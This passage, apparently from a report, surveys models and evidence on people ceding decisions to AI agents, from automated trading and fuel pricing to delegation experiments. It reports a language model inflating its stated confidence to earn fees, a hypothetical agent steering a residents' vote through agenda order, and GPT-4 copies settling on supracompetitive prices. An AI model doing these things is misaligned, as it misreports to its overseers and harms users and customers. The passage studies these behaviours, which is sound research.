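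The game also assumes that faster service only moves customers from one firm to the other. If it brought each firm more than 2 in new business, both would be better off without review. Human review would still disappear, but the firms would face no dilemma. A model in which firms regret the outcome therefore covers only some of the cases in which human control is lost.

### Private habits and lock-in

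People who use AI have more options than the two firms, which either review or don't. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) sorts users' behavior into five strategies. The most demanding user accepts a conclusion only after rebuilding the reasoning herself. Another refines drafts with the system over many turns, and a third audits the output before using it. A selective user adjusts her effort to what is at stake. The least demanding user accepts whatever the system produces unless an error is obvious.

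People move between these strategies as they gain experience. In Hila's model, a user's next strategy depends on her trust in the system, the errors she has noticed, how burdensome she finds checking, and her history and temperament. A user who wants understanding tends to delegate more as her trust grows, then less when she finds mistakes. A user who mainly wants output starts out trusting and rarely checks, so she rarely finds the errors that would make her check more. Hila calls this throughput lock-in. It can occur without a competitor, and it describes how review can lapse in a household.

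To extend the model from one user to a society, Hila pairs users who either verify where needed (responsible users) or delegate everything. A user's payoff is highest when they delegate and the other verifies, second when both verify, third when both delegate, and lowest when only they verify. The payoffs in the two-firm game have the same order (5.5, 5, 3 and 2.5), so it is also a prisoner's dilemma.

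Hila then adapts an equation from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who explained how an inferior technology can stay dominant once enough people use it. The benefit of a method to each of its users is

U(n) = P(n) / C + r·n

where n is the number of users, P(n) the quality of the results, C the effort each user spends, and r the advantage she gets from every other person who works the same way. Arthur's users gain steadily as more people join. Hila instead lets quality fall once delegation becomes widespread, because errors spread and people get worse at judging the output.

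Invented numbers show how lock-in could arise from the equation, for which the paper gives no values. Suppose that 100 people do similar work, and each person's score is the quality of their work divided by the hours it takes, plus 0.02 for each person who works the same way. Checked work has a quality of 10 and takes two hours. Unchecked work takes one hour, and its quality falls from 8 when few people delegate to 4 when everyone does. If everyone checks, each person scores 10/2 + 2 = 7. The first person to stop checking scores about 8, so others follow. Once everyone has stopped, each scores 4 + 2 = 6, which is less than before, but anyone who goes back to checking alone scores only about 5. If the quality of unchecked work fell below 3, checking alone would score higher and people would start to return to it. Hila accepts that lock-in can become unstable in this way as undetected errors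 build up.

Lock-in is one of three outcomes the paper considers plausible. In the second, a minority of users remains careful, partly because people care what their colleagues think of unchecked work. In the third, institutions introduce audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use, which change the payoffs much as the charge does for the two firms.

Hila also relies partly on conversation. In a small start-up where everyone wants a good product, each person may do best by being open about AI use as long as the others are open too. An agreement to be open will then hold, because nobody gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, people gain by breaking such an agreement, and talk alone does not change that. Hila's answer draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that reasoned discussion creates commitments people feel bound to keep. This is plausible for six colleagues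 who will meet again tomorrow, but much less plausible for millions of agent owners who never meet.

The order of the payoffs is the weakest assumption. Hila stipulates it instead of deriving it from the effort of checking or measuring it in real users, and the dilemma follows directly from it. In the two-firm game, cutting the speed advantage from 2 to 1.4 was enough to remove the dilemma, so real users might or might not face one. The paper is also mostly about chatbots, whose users see the output before they act on it, whereas the owner of a personal agent may see nothing until the agent has acted.

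### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, ask who can settle an outcome, leaving payoffs aside. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines as a set of voters whose shared preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference. A single voter who is decisive is called a dictator. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any member.

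Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people lose agency. Disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share in deciding, and agenda control lets AI systems shape the options that people choose from.

A hypothetical committee illustrates what the metrics detect. Five residents of a block of flats decide by majority how to spend the repair fund. Any three of them form a majority, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people. If the managing company abolishes two seats because software now handles routine repairs, the number of minimal coalitions falls to three, each with two people, which makes the disenfranchisement easy to see.

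AI enfranchisement is harder to notice. Suppose the committee keeps its five votes, but busy members start letting their personal agents vote for them.

| Votes cast by agents | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three, so a metric based only on their number or size would show no change. Their composition changes a great deal, starting with the first handover, which removes six of the ten coalitions made up only of people. The third handover is the same act that two neighbours have already performed, but it has the biggest consequence, because the agents can then decide matters by themselves and the remaining people no longer can.

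Correlation between agents would make this worse. If two agents run on the same model and always vote alike, a vote from any one of the three remaining residents gives them a majority, and all three must vote together to outvote them.

### The power of the shortlist

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route, because people never learn about the options the AI leaves out. But an agent can steer a vote even when everyone sees all the options.

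In the earlier case of five human residents, an agent that decides only which proposals they vote on, and in what order, can still get the outcome it favours. The fund can pay for the roof, the lift or the garden. Two residents rank them roof, lift, garden. Two others rank them lift, garden, roof, and the last ranks them garden, roof, lift. The current plan is the garden, but the agent favours the roof. It first proposes replacing the garden with the lift, which four of the five prefer. It then proposes replacing the lift with the roof, which three of the five prefer. The roof wins, although three of the five prefer the garden to it. The residents voted freely, and all ten minimal coalitions still consisted entirely of people.

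Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, the agenda setter has no vote but makes a series of proposals, and everyone knows everyone's preferences. The setter has dictatorial power if those preferences are manipulable, which roughly means that for any policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The residents' preferences meet this condition, and the agent would get its roof even if all the residents looked ahead to the second vote.

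This result applies to personal agents. The woman on the train who approved her insurance saw only one option, which an agent had selected. She was decisive in the formal sense, because nothing would have happened without her consent. Applying the RAND metrics to her case would require judging how far the agent had shaped her choice, which a count of approvals does not measure.

### The end state and the monitoring proposals

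Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This coalition resembles the dictator in a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The theorem shows that a voting method must have a dictator if it always ranks three or more options consistently, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options solely by how the voters rank those two. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann later analysed the decisive coalitions under such a method. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains that, by their result, every decisive coalition in a finite group contains one particular voter, who can decide alone. Majority voting has no dictator, but it can rank options inconsistently. The agent had its chance because the residents preferred the roof to the lift, the lift to the garden and the garden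 to the roof.

A terminal state in this sense need not involve AI. A human autocrat would also be a single minimal coalition, and so would five people who act only when they all agree. Whether the structure is alarming depends on who is in the coalition.

The mathematics also does not prove that people could never recover from such a state. Boudreaux's reasons, in the RAND interview, are practical: AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many organisations at once would be costly. A model that MIT describes supports the point about skills. When agents are very accurate, individuals have less reason to do the learning that maintains the shared stock of knowledge. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the stock of shared knowledge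 has a tipping point.

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should develop evaluations of how AI changes the structure of human decision-making, alongside existing tests of capability and safety. In high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, policymakers should consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. On the residents' committee, requiring a person in every such coalition would allow two agents but not a third. Organisations and governments should also track who makes up these coalitions over years, since no single change looks catastrophic. Finally, organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making, which is the closest of the four proposals to a measure of reversibility. To keep that option, they would need to preserve the necessary expertise and institutions.

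Boudreaux adds some simpler warning signs in the RAND interview: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" based on the research. The override rate alone doesn't show how well people review recommendations. Suppose a reviewer rejects 2 recommendations out of 100. She may have caught the agent's only two mistakes, or caught two of ten and let eight through. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to check a sample of the decisions independently.

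The model's weakest assumption is that an observer can tell who is decisive. This is fairly easy on a committee with written rules, but harder in a firm where a manager signs whatever the agent prepares. On paper, the manager belongs to every decisive coalition, but may have no influence at all. The model also concerns groups that decide together, whereas the owners of personal agents mostly decide separately, and nobody votes on questions such as whether insurers should keep dealing with customers by phone.

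### An agent that is paid to sound confident

A principal who cannot check everything an agent does can use the agent's own estimate of its chances of success to decide what to check. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the agent earns a fee each time the user relies on it.

The user in the game can do a task herself, which always succeeds, or pay the agent to attempt it for less than her own effort would cost her. Suppose success is worth £100 to her, doing the task herself costs £40 in effort, and the agent charges £10. Doing it herself gives her a certain £60. Delegating gives her, on average, £100 times the agent's chance of success, minus £10, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 70%.

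The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report the truth. Strategic agents choose whichever report will earn them the most fees over two rounds, and they keep the fee even when they fail. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is, and unless she gives it the task, she doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

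Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report, she would blame failures on bad luck. A strategic agent would therefore claim high confidence even on a hard task, because failing would not hurt its reputation.

The agent exaggerates its confidence more when it has less to lose from a failure. If its reputation is strong enough to survive one failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next job, it weighs the current fee against the next one. For an agent that fails 80% of hard tasks, bluffing earns the current fee but has an 80% chance of losing the next. The agent therefore always bluffs if it values the two fees equally, but only some of the time if it values the next fee twice as much. Understating its confidence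 can also benefit the agent, but only when the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority and treats a report of low confidence as the better sign.

The researchers then put a large language model in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success, so that any false report had to come from the incentives. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances on easy tasks. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the best strategy was to bluff every time, the model bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

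In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated how likely it was to be right. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points outside the game, and the game's incentives doubled that gap. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its answers were correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it. An owner who reviewed only the work her agent was unsure about would miss many more errors under the game's incentives.

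Arghal and colleagues calculate that, given the measured behaviour, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A sceptical user recovers less than a third of this loss. She cannot recover the rest, however well she understands the agent's motives, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. More capable agents reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic and all are able, the trusting user still loses 36% of the possible gains. If fewer than about 64% are able, she would do better without an agent.

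The weakest assumption is that the agent has a motive to seek fees. The experiment gave the language model this motive, so it doesn't show whether agents on sale have one. Arghal and colleagues point out that such a motive could arise without developers intending it, since training on human feedback can produce flattery and deception. The results probably understate the problem in another way, because they assume the user learns at once whether a delegated task succeeded. In practice, a householder may not discover that she has no flood insurance until there is a flood.

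### Delegation that improves cooperation

In some models, however, delegation makes groups more successful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that use evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members tend to copy successful strategies.

One formal model concerns the collective-risk dilemma. Six neighbours, for example, have £40 each and need £120 between them for a flood barrier. They pay in several rounds, and if they fall short, each will probably lose whatever money they kept. If everyone gives £20, they reach the target and keep £20 each. But each would like to give less and let the others make up the difference. Someone who sees a neighbour give nothing in the first round may get angry and stop giving, and the group then misses its target.

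An agent that pays according to instructions fixed in advance cannot act out of anger. Han and colleagues describe such delegation as a form of commitment, and laboratory games with human players also point to this benefit. In the evolutionary model, people who play for themselves can make mistakes during play, while people who delegate can make mistakes when programming the agent. When both options are available, choosing a ready-made agent is best in the long run. Han and colleagues call the model's explanation tentative, and it seems to depend on the mix of strategies in the population, such as contributing fairly, making up for others' shortfalls, and responding in kind.

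Cooperative agents do not always make their human partners more cooperative. In some models, a small fraction of agents that cooperate unconditionally can stabilise cooperation in a whole population. In another, the adapting players cooperate less once they find the agents cooperative enough to exploit. Agents that always give way to the people around them would benefit those people at the expense of the agents' own principals.

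Commitment would not necessarily help the two firms either. A firm that orders its agent to wait for review no matter what will earn 2.5, while its rival skips review and earns 5.5. The neighbours are better placed because the barrier has a threshold, so if the other five give £20 each, the sixth loses more by withholding her share than by paying it. The firms need a conditional commitment, in which each keeps review for as long as the other does. If each could verify the other's instruction, both would earn 5, and breaking the arrangement would leave them with 3.

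### Where the assumptions part

The models' conclusions about delegation differ largely because their assumptions differ about how loyal the agent is, whether people can take back control, and what counts as a bad result.

| Model | Whose interests the agent serves | Returning to human decisions | The bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | Its owner's, with some errors | Possible at any time, but it loses customers | Lower profits for both firms |
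| Hila | The user's in part, though suppliers profit from heavy use | Harder as others delegate and judgement fades | Declining quality of everyone's work |
| Moon and Boudreaux | The model does not depend on it | Perhaps impossible from the terminal state | Too few people in decisive coalitions |
| Arghal and colleagues | Its own, if it is strategic | Always possible, with no loss of skill | The user loses the gains from delegation |
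| Collective-risk model | Its principal's | Often ruled out until the game ends | The group misses its target |

Being unable to take a decision back is a danger in the RAND model and a benefit in the collective-risk dilemma, mainly because it lasts longer in the RAND model. The neighbours' instructions bind them for a single game, after which they can choose another agent or play for themselves, whereas the RAND end state is permanent. A one-year mandate could provide some of the commitment without the permanence, provided that the person who granted it could still do the job when it expired.

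The models also differ on whether it matters who makes a decision when the outcome is good. Han and colleagues cite work on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In that model, AI delegates learn how absent residents tend to vote and vote in their place. The results come close to those of a full turnout, and minorities get their way more often. By the RAND count, the same delegates erode human agency because they replace people in decisive coalitions. Both assessments can be correct, since a resident who never attends may get the spending she wants and still lose the practice of arguing for it. If her preferences change, the delegate will also keep voting for the old ones until she corrects it.

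Limits on what agents may do can matter as much as who uses them. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models the spread of AI on an electrical grid. In this model, AI could undermine efficiency when three conditions hold: enough players use it, clearly inefficient decisions are possible, and nothing restricts the players' choice of actions. A grid operator who rules out the most damaging actions can therefore prevent some of the harm without having a person review every decision. The two-firm game and Hila's dilemma do not include this option, because their players can only choose whether to review.

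## Earlier evidence from automated trading and pricing

Software took over many decisions in financial markets and at petrol stations years before anyone sold a personal agent. Both industries kept detailed records, so we can use them to test some of the models' assumptions. In share trading, people stopped approving individual orders because they could not keep up with their rivals' software. Exchanges and regulators later regained some control by limiting what the software could do, much as the grid operator in the last model could rule out the most damaging actions.

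### The race for speed in trading

An electronic exchange matches offers to buy with offers to sell, and it fills offers at the same price in the order they arrive. Being first is especially valuable when two products track the same stocks. The E-mini, which trades in Chicago, is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. SPY, a fund that trades mainly on exchanges around New York, holds shares in the same companies. If the E-mini's price rises, a trader can sell it and buy SPY before SPY catches up, making an almost riskless profit through what economists call arbitrage.

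Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange records precise to the millisecond to measure how long these arbitrage opportunities lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Firms spent heavily on speed. In 2010, a company called Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cost about $300 million and cut the round trip by roughly three milliseconds. The spending changed which firms made the profits, but the opportunities remained as profitable as before.

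A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button after seeing a light, so a trader who insisted on approving each order would have missed the typical opportunity even in 2005. People were therefore already excluded from these trades before the typical opportunity shortened to 7 milliseconds. That later change reflected a race among machines, in which any firm that slowed down would have lost trades to faster rivals.

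Budish and colleagues blame the exchanges' rules for the speed race. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader whose machine was one millisecond faster would benefit only from news that arrived during the one millisecond in each hundred when she could still submit an order and her rivals could not. This rule would remove most of the reward for speed, but it would not bring people back into the decisions, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve anything.

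The pressure to automate was weaker where speed mattered less. A pension fund that builds up a holding over several weeks loses little if someone spends an hour considering the decision. Machines took over placing orders, where milliseconds mattered, more completely than choosing what to own.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report. According to the report, prices were already volatile that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. The report did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

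People at the company chose how much to sell and left the pace to a program. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This instruction was weak because high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. High-speed traders were buying contracts and passing them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even with no new buyers.

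The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold that many using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, the sale took more than five hours.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause guards against a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades (IFM, 2011). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return and started the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account, since the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day just as the pause began.

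A rule that people had written in advance automatically paused the market that afternoon. The pause lasted five seconds, which was too short for anyone to study what was happening. Most of the orders that ended the fall probably came from other machines.

Trading in individual shares then got worse. Many firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that these pauses for human judgement made the market less stable for several minutes. Almost nobody was left to take the other side of some orders, which were filled at placeholder prices, known as stub quotes, such as one cent or $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them afterwards.

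The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes of the sell order and finished the day down 347. Waddell & Reed disputed its part in the fall. It said in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its sales made up about 1% of the day's volume and that markets normally absorbed sales of that size easily. Its defence is compatible with the regulators' account, because the damage depended on how other firms' programs reacted. Waddell & Reed might have slowed the sale by reviewing its own orders more carefully, but it would not have learned what those programs were about to do.

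### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost money on 1 August 2012 because of a fault inside the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes the fault.

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, received large orders and split each into smaller ones that it sent to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, included a counter that stopped the router from sending more once the small orders had filled the large one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

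In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally review them, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to fill the same customer orders over and over, because it no longer counted what it had already traded.

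The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block an order. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

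Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following year.

People at Knight were on the loop the whole time, with the authority to interrupt the system, but they did not know what to switch off. The SEC found that Knight had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The account in which the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

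### From approving orders to setting limits

American regulators adopted the market access rule in November 2010, before Knight's losses. It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or seem to repeat earlier orders. Brokers must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

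After the flash crash, regulators also banned stub quotes, introduced trading pauses for individual shares and revised the rules for halting the whole market. These pauses and halts give people very different amounts of time to think.

| Control | What sets it off | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the E-mini | Stop-loss orders would push the price too far | Five seconds in 2010 |
| Pause in one share | The price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | Five minutes |
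| Halt of all US share trading | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13% | Fifteen minutes |
| Closure for the day | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Until the next trading day |
| Limit on a broker's orders | An order would break the firm's own threshold | Until staff decide whether to raise it |

The fifteen-minute halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

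People therefore moved from approving orders to deciding how much a machine may trade and when it must stop. Whether this is meaningful human control depends on the two conditions described earlier, tracking and tracing. A capital limit tracks one human reason, the wish to stay solvent, but it doesn't separate sensible trades from foolish ones. If a faulty program makes a thousand small, slightly bad trades a day, the limit won't stop it. A spending cap of £500 wouldn't have protected the householder by the river either, because the policy without flood cover cost only £395.

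Tracing requires somebody to understand the system and answer for it, and the chief executive's annual certificate is meant to ensure this. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the losses. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that the controls themselves complied, and he did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements to him with a similar mistake. Signing a certificate every year can become a formality, as can tapping a phone to approve an agent's action.

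Limits still let people control the size of a disaster, which approving individual orders could no longer do at this speed. They work best when people can quantify the danger in advance and someone has tested what happens when the machine reaches the limit. Reversibility improved only partly, because a firm that knows which system is at fault can disconnect it immediately but cannot return to approving orders by hand and stay in high-speed trading.

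### German petrol stations

Petrol stations adopted pricing software even though they were not competing to act within milliseconds. Germany requires them to report their price changes so that drivers can compare prices, which gives researchers an unusually full record. The record does not show whether a person or software sets the prices, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer which stations had started to use software.

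Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain the method in a 2023 article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to its rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they picked the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' advertising suggests such software became widely available. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose product German stations widely adopted.

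Adopters might have earned more for some other reason, such as better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from headquarters, which could lead a station to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local trade. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. The effect was much stronger where a station had local rivals.

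In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if every station adopted automated pricing. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than where none did. Their 2020 working paper found the same pattern but a smaller increase. Margins rose 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted, and the market's margins didn't change when only one of the two did.

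Fast reactions by pricing software can explain why drivers pay more. Suppose two stations each sell 250 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, and so earn €25 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents, sells 400 litres an hour and earns €32. Once its rival matches the cut, both sell 250 litres an hour again and earn €20. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station gains €70, which it loses over the next 14 hours at the lower margin. If the rival's software responds in five minutes, the station gains about 58 cents and loses it in seven minutes, so cutting prices is no longer worthwhile. The team found that in markets where all stations had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

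Both owners in this study earned more after handing over their pricing, at the expense of drivers who had no part in the decision, whereas both firms in the two-firm game ended up poorer after dropping review. The study also gives little support to the general claim that those who keep people in charge lose out to rivals. A lone adopter may have taken customers from its neighbour, but the researchers could not tell, because they had data on prices but not sales.

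More review by owners would not have helped the drivers either. Software suppliers say most of their customers let the program set prices without human intervention, but an owner who did check would have found healthy profits and no error to correct. The law also offers limited help. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities look for communication between rivals, and that in most countries a station can adopt the software on its own without breaking competition law. They also know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

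The study's main weakness is that it identifies adopters by their behaviour, so it might mistake a station that hired a more attentive pricing manager for one that adopted the software. The researchers also cannot tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, which matters because a shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. Evidence from Sweden is less worrying. Swedish records from 2021 to 2023 showed which stations used which software, and the handful that used AI had somewhat lower margins on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations used AI, the Swedish data provide little evidence about markets where every rival has the same kind of system.

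### Pricing by language models

Older pricing programs learned by trial and error, and in simulations they could need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. Language models have already learned a good deal about business before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. They told the models to seek high long-run profits but did not mention cooperating with the other seller, and the models could not talk to each other. The models still settled on prices above the competitive level.

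Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. With the other wording, the models' written plans showed more concern about starting a price war. An owner could easily choose between the two wordings without knowing that the choice affects what customers pay.

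Language models also weaken one proposed remedy. Clark and Ershov note that a conventional algorithm's pricing rule is written in code, so an authority could ban rules that punish price cuts. A language model contains no such rule for an inspector to read. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. That would still work, and it is roughly what Fish and her colleagues did. Their experiment shows what language models can do in a simple market, but it isn't evidence that shops using them have raised prices.

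### How far the comparison reaches

People who own personal agents probably face less pressure than share traders, since few of their decisions depend on milliseconds. Applying for a flat with forty applicants is a closer example of the pressure they face.

Limits would also be harder to impose on personal agents than on automated trading. Every E-mini order passes through one exchange, which can stop them all at once. Personal agents work through websites, email, telephone calls and many payment systems, so nobody could halt them all in one place. Meta could pause every Muse agent, and a card company could refuse payments, but neither could stop the copies of OpenClaw on people's own computers. Some of their actions would be harder to reverse too. Nobody can recall a promise that an agent has made by email, whereas exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of May 2010 the same day.

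A trading system does one kind of task with results measured in money, so its owner can set a numerical limit. A personal agent might spend £30, accept an invitation and tell an insurer about building work, but only the spending has an obvious cap. Brokers also hold licences and employ compliance staff, and a regulator can inspect and fine them. Householders have none of this, which is why proposals to apply such limits to AI agents mostly concern the companies that supply them.

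The petrol stations resemble the market for personal agents more closely. They have many separate owners, some of whom share a supplier, and their decisions don't all pass through one exchange. But researchers could detect the software's effect only because German law makes every station's prices public. The terms that personal agents accept for their owners are mostly private, so a similar rise in prices could go unnoticed for much longer.

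## Experiments on people who may delegate to an AI agent

The German price records show what happened after petrol stations adopted software, but not how willingly the owners gave up the decision or what they would have earned by keeping it. Researchers can study both questions in experiments by offering people an agent, recording when they use it, and comparing their results with those of people who had none.

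### Three kinds of help in one game

The Advisor, Coach and Delegate described earlier come from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Each player began with coloured chips and knew what they were worth to her, but not to the others. In each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade. Players received a $10 fee plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, that depended on how much their chips had gained in value.

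Trades create value because players value the chips differently. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 40 cents to Ben, while a green chip is worth 80 cents to Ana and 30 cents to Ben. If Ana gives seven red chips for three green ones, she gains $1.00 and Ben gains $1.90. An even swap of three for three creates a total of only $2.10, rather than $2.90, though it looks fairer to many people.

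Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate. All three kinds ran on the same Google model. Players could change the Advisor's recommendations and disregard the Coach's comments on their drafts. They could read the Delegate's reasons but could not alter or stop its moves. On any turn, they could also ignore the AI and choose their own move.

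| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Average value created by an accepted AI-assisted proposal | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average value created by an accepted manual proposal | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gains, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

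The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Those who preferred the Advisor often mentioned keeping control. Their reluctance to delegate is evidence against the idea that people hand over decisions as soon as a machine can make them. But the players were less cautious in the game than in their answers. When the Delegate was the only help available, they let it make almost half of their proposals, nearly as many as they made with the Advisor's help.

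Groups without AI, taken from an earlier study, had achieved about 54% of the possible gains in their games. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62%. If the Delegate made no difference, an improvement this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit for significance. But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the earlier groups, which made a chance finding more likely. A standard correction for this raises the figure to 10%. The improvement is therefore promising but not firm evidence for delegation. The Advisor and the Coach produced no clear improvement with or without the correction.

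### The price of stepping in

In the Advisor games, accepted proposals made with the AI created about 20% more value than those made without it, yet players made 45% of their proposals on their own. They changed 29% of the offers the AI recommended before sending them, and they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. The Coach influenced players less than the Advisor did. Only 30% of players with the Coach changed an offer after getting its advice, and they kept their first decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time.

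Zhu and colleagues call this the human filter and argue that the Delegate did better because it bypassed the filter. Their figures support only part of this explanation. The Advisor and Delegate games had almost the same number of accepted AI-assisted proposals (158 and 160), and those in the Advisor games were nearly as valuable. Most of the difference between the two came from the proposals that people made by hand, which were much better in the Delegate games. Players may have learned from the bolder trades that the Delegate showed them. Skilled bargainers may also have been the ones who chose to play by hand when the alternative was to give up the move entirely.

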